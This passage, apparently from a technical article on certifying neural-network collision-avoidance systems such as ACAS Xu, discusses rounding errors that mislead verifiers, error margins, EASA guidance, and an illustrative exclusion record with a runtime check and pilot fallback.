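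To demonstrate the gap, Szász and colleagues altered networks so that their behaviour depended on the computer running them. Every verifier they tested gave wrong assurances about these networks. Because they altered the networks deliberately, the experiment does not show how often ordinary networks are affected. In an ordinary collision-avoidance network, rounding would probably matter mainly where two advisories have almost equal scores.

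One remedy is to prove the property with a margin for rounding error. Each neuron in the later layers of an ACAS Xu network adds 50 products and a constant. By a standard error formula, single-precision rounding changes this result by at most about three millionths of the sum of its terms' absolute values, whatever the order of addition. An engineer can carry this error through the layers and require the gap between the correct advisory's score and the next best to exceed the accumulated error. The engineer could also use fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding errors are easier to bound, or run the actual aircraft software on every rounded input, as Jia and Rinard's method allows.

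EASA asks companies to show that converting the network into aircraft software has not damaged its properties, and expects this to require specific methods such as formal verification. Companies also have to assess differences between the computers used for training and those on the aircraft.

The verifier itself may contain a fault. EASA proposes that an AI-based tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently checks its output, but does need it if safety work relies on unchecked output. The same principle would make sense for verifiers, although most do not use AI.

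### An example record for one exclusion

The record below is an illustration with invented error limits and does not come from a certified system. It concerns the two distances in the network that Liu and colleagues analysed: $d_v$, from the planned route, and $d_i$, from the starting point. Both use the same scale from 0 to 1.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rule | verify only inputs with $d_v \le d_i + 0.001$ |
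| Reason | the route passes through the starting point, so the ownship cannot be further from the route than from that point |
| Source | the navigation requirements that define both distances, and a code review confirming that both use the same position estimate |
| Margin | 0.001; analysis shows that rounding can make $d_v$ exceed $d_i$ by at most 0.0001 |
| Effect | the proof covers 50.1% of the square of possible pairs |
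| Runtime check | before each decision, test whether $d_v - d_i \le 0.0009$; if not, withhold the network's advisory, switch to the fallback and alert the pilot |
| Tests outside the region | feed in impossible pairs and confirm that the check rejects them |
| Approval | a navigation expert and an independent verification engineer review the rule; the head of the safety assessment signs it; the aviation authority accepts or rejects it with the rest of the evidence |
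| Review again if | the route definition, the scaling or the navigation software changes |

The runtime limit lies between the largest expected rounding error and the edge of the verified region. The check therefore accepts every correctly calculated pair, and its own rounding error cannot make it accept a pair that the proof does not cover.

A change of route in flight could still invalidate the rule. If the crew accepts a new route that does not pass through the original starting point, but the software continues to measure $d_i$ from there, the ownship could be 3 km from the starting point and 5 km from the route. The check would reject this real situation, and the pilot would lose the network's advice until the two distances satisfied the rule again. The developers would have to reset the starting point with each new route, or remove the exclusion and verify the whole square.
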